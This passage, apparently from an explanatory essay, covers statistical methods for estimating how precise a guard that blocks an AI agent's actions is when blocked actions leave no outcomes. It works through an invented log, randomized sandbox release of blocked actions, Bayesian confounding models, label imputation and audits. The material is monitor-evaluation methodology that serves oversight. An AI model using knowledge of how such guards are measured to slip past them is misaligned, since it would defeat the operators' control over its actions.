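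Neither limit helps much with a suspicious kind of action that the guard always blocks. Nobody can observe the outcomes of those actions, and the lack of evidence then becomes a reason to keep blocking them. Letting some of them run at random would supply the missing outcomes. For an interval from 0 to 100%, the random rule with the smallest maximum regret lets one action in 21 run, or about 48 of 1,000. If those actions ran in a sandbox, they would do little damage, and their outcomes would be enough to estimate precision to within about 14 percentage points.

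### Using a distribution instead of a range

Some researchers think a range wastes information because it does not show which values are more plausible. They prefer to calculate a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, which also gives the average that a decision maker needs.

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) predicts how many defendants would fail to appear in court if an algorithm decided who had to pay bail. The data cover 165,055 nonviolent cases in a large US jurisdiction, where judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those defendants failed to appear. The researchers gave each defendant an unknown score for whatever the judge noticed but nobody recorded, such as demeanour. In their model, a higher score makes the judge more likely to require bail and the defendant more likely to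 miss court. They put priors on the scores and on the strength of both effects, then combined these priors with the data.

A test of the method used synthetic outcomes created from the real cases, so the result of every possible decision was known. Most of the defendants' recorded features were then hidden. The method's 95% bands contained the true results whether the features kept were age alone, age and gender, or age, gender and the number of missed court dates. The bands were narrower when fewer features were hidden.

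An earlier method, which swept over a fixed range of parameter values, did worse. It assumed that a hidden factor could at most double the odds of both bail and failure to appear, or triple them in a second version. Its bands often missed the truth, and their width hardly changed with the amount of hidden information. The Bayesian method has a real advantage here, although the earlier method's bands would have contained the truth more often if the researchers had allowed a stronger hidden factor.

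Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary information comes from the model and the priors. Their results barely changed when they varied the number of risk groups and the prior on how much the effects could differ between neighbouring groups. But they did not vary the prior on the basic strength of the hidden factor in those checks.

That prior would strongly affect an estimate of a guard's precision. Let a be the effect of a one-unit increase in the hidden score on the log-odds of harm, and g its effect on the log-odds of a block. When harm and blocks are both rare, the outcome ratio is approximately e<sup>ag</sup>. If a and g are both 1, the ratio is about 2.7, and precision in the undivided log is about 0.5%. If a and g are equal, both must be at least 2.4 for precision to reach 60%. The prior that Jung and colleagues used for the first risk group gives each effect less than a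 2% chance of being that large. An analyst who used it would conclude that the guard's precision was very low, and the undivided log contains almost no information that could correct this mistake.

In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) propose a simpler method for estimating precision when some labels are missing. They assign each missing label a probability of being positive, fill in the missing labels at random using those probabilities, and calculate precision. Repeating this produces a distribution of precision values. The paper describes worst-case bounds as "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner".

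The method was tested on six datasets with 10% to 30% of the labels missing, using three ways to choose the probability that each missing label was positive. When 30% were missing at random, a model calibrated on labelled cases gave an average error in precision of about 0.015, compared with about 0.045 for setting every probability to one half and 0.06 for using the overall rate of positives. The calibrated model's advantage was less reliable when labels were not missing at random. If only 10% or 20% of the missing labels were positive, its estimates of the uncertainty about precision were worse than those from the two simpler methods.

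In a guard's log, every label that precision depends on is missing. The same three choices give the following results for the invented log.

| Probability that a blocked action is harmful | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| Executed harm rate, 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 to 0.5% |
| Executed harm rate for the same kind of action | 8% | 6% to 10% |

The intervals are narrow because the method treats the labels as independent, so errors in individual labels tend to cancel. But an error in the assigned probabilities affects all 1,000 labels in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates errors in the probabilities as long as the probabilities are correct on average. But if the guard is better than chance at finding harmful actions, probabilities learned from executed actions will not be correct on average for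 blocked ones.

An analyst could put a prior on the outcome ratio, but the log contains no information about the ratio, so the resulting estimate of precision would only restate the prior. For example, if every ratio from 1 to 10 within each kind of action is equally likely, precision is between 8% and 80%, with a mean of 44%. An audit would add information. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen blocks were harmful, an analyst who had considered all values of precision equally likely would now estimate it at about 60%. An analyst whose prior was centred on 8% and had as much weight as 100 audited blocks would estimate it at only 34%.

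Analysts who disagree about the distribution may still agree on what to do. An operator who averages losses needs to know only whether the mean is above 4.8%. The estimates of 8%, 34%, 44%, 50% and 60% support keeping the guard's blocks as a group, and only the 0.2% estimate supports removing them. That estimate is the easiest to reject because it ignores the recorded difference between destructive commands and everything else.
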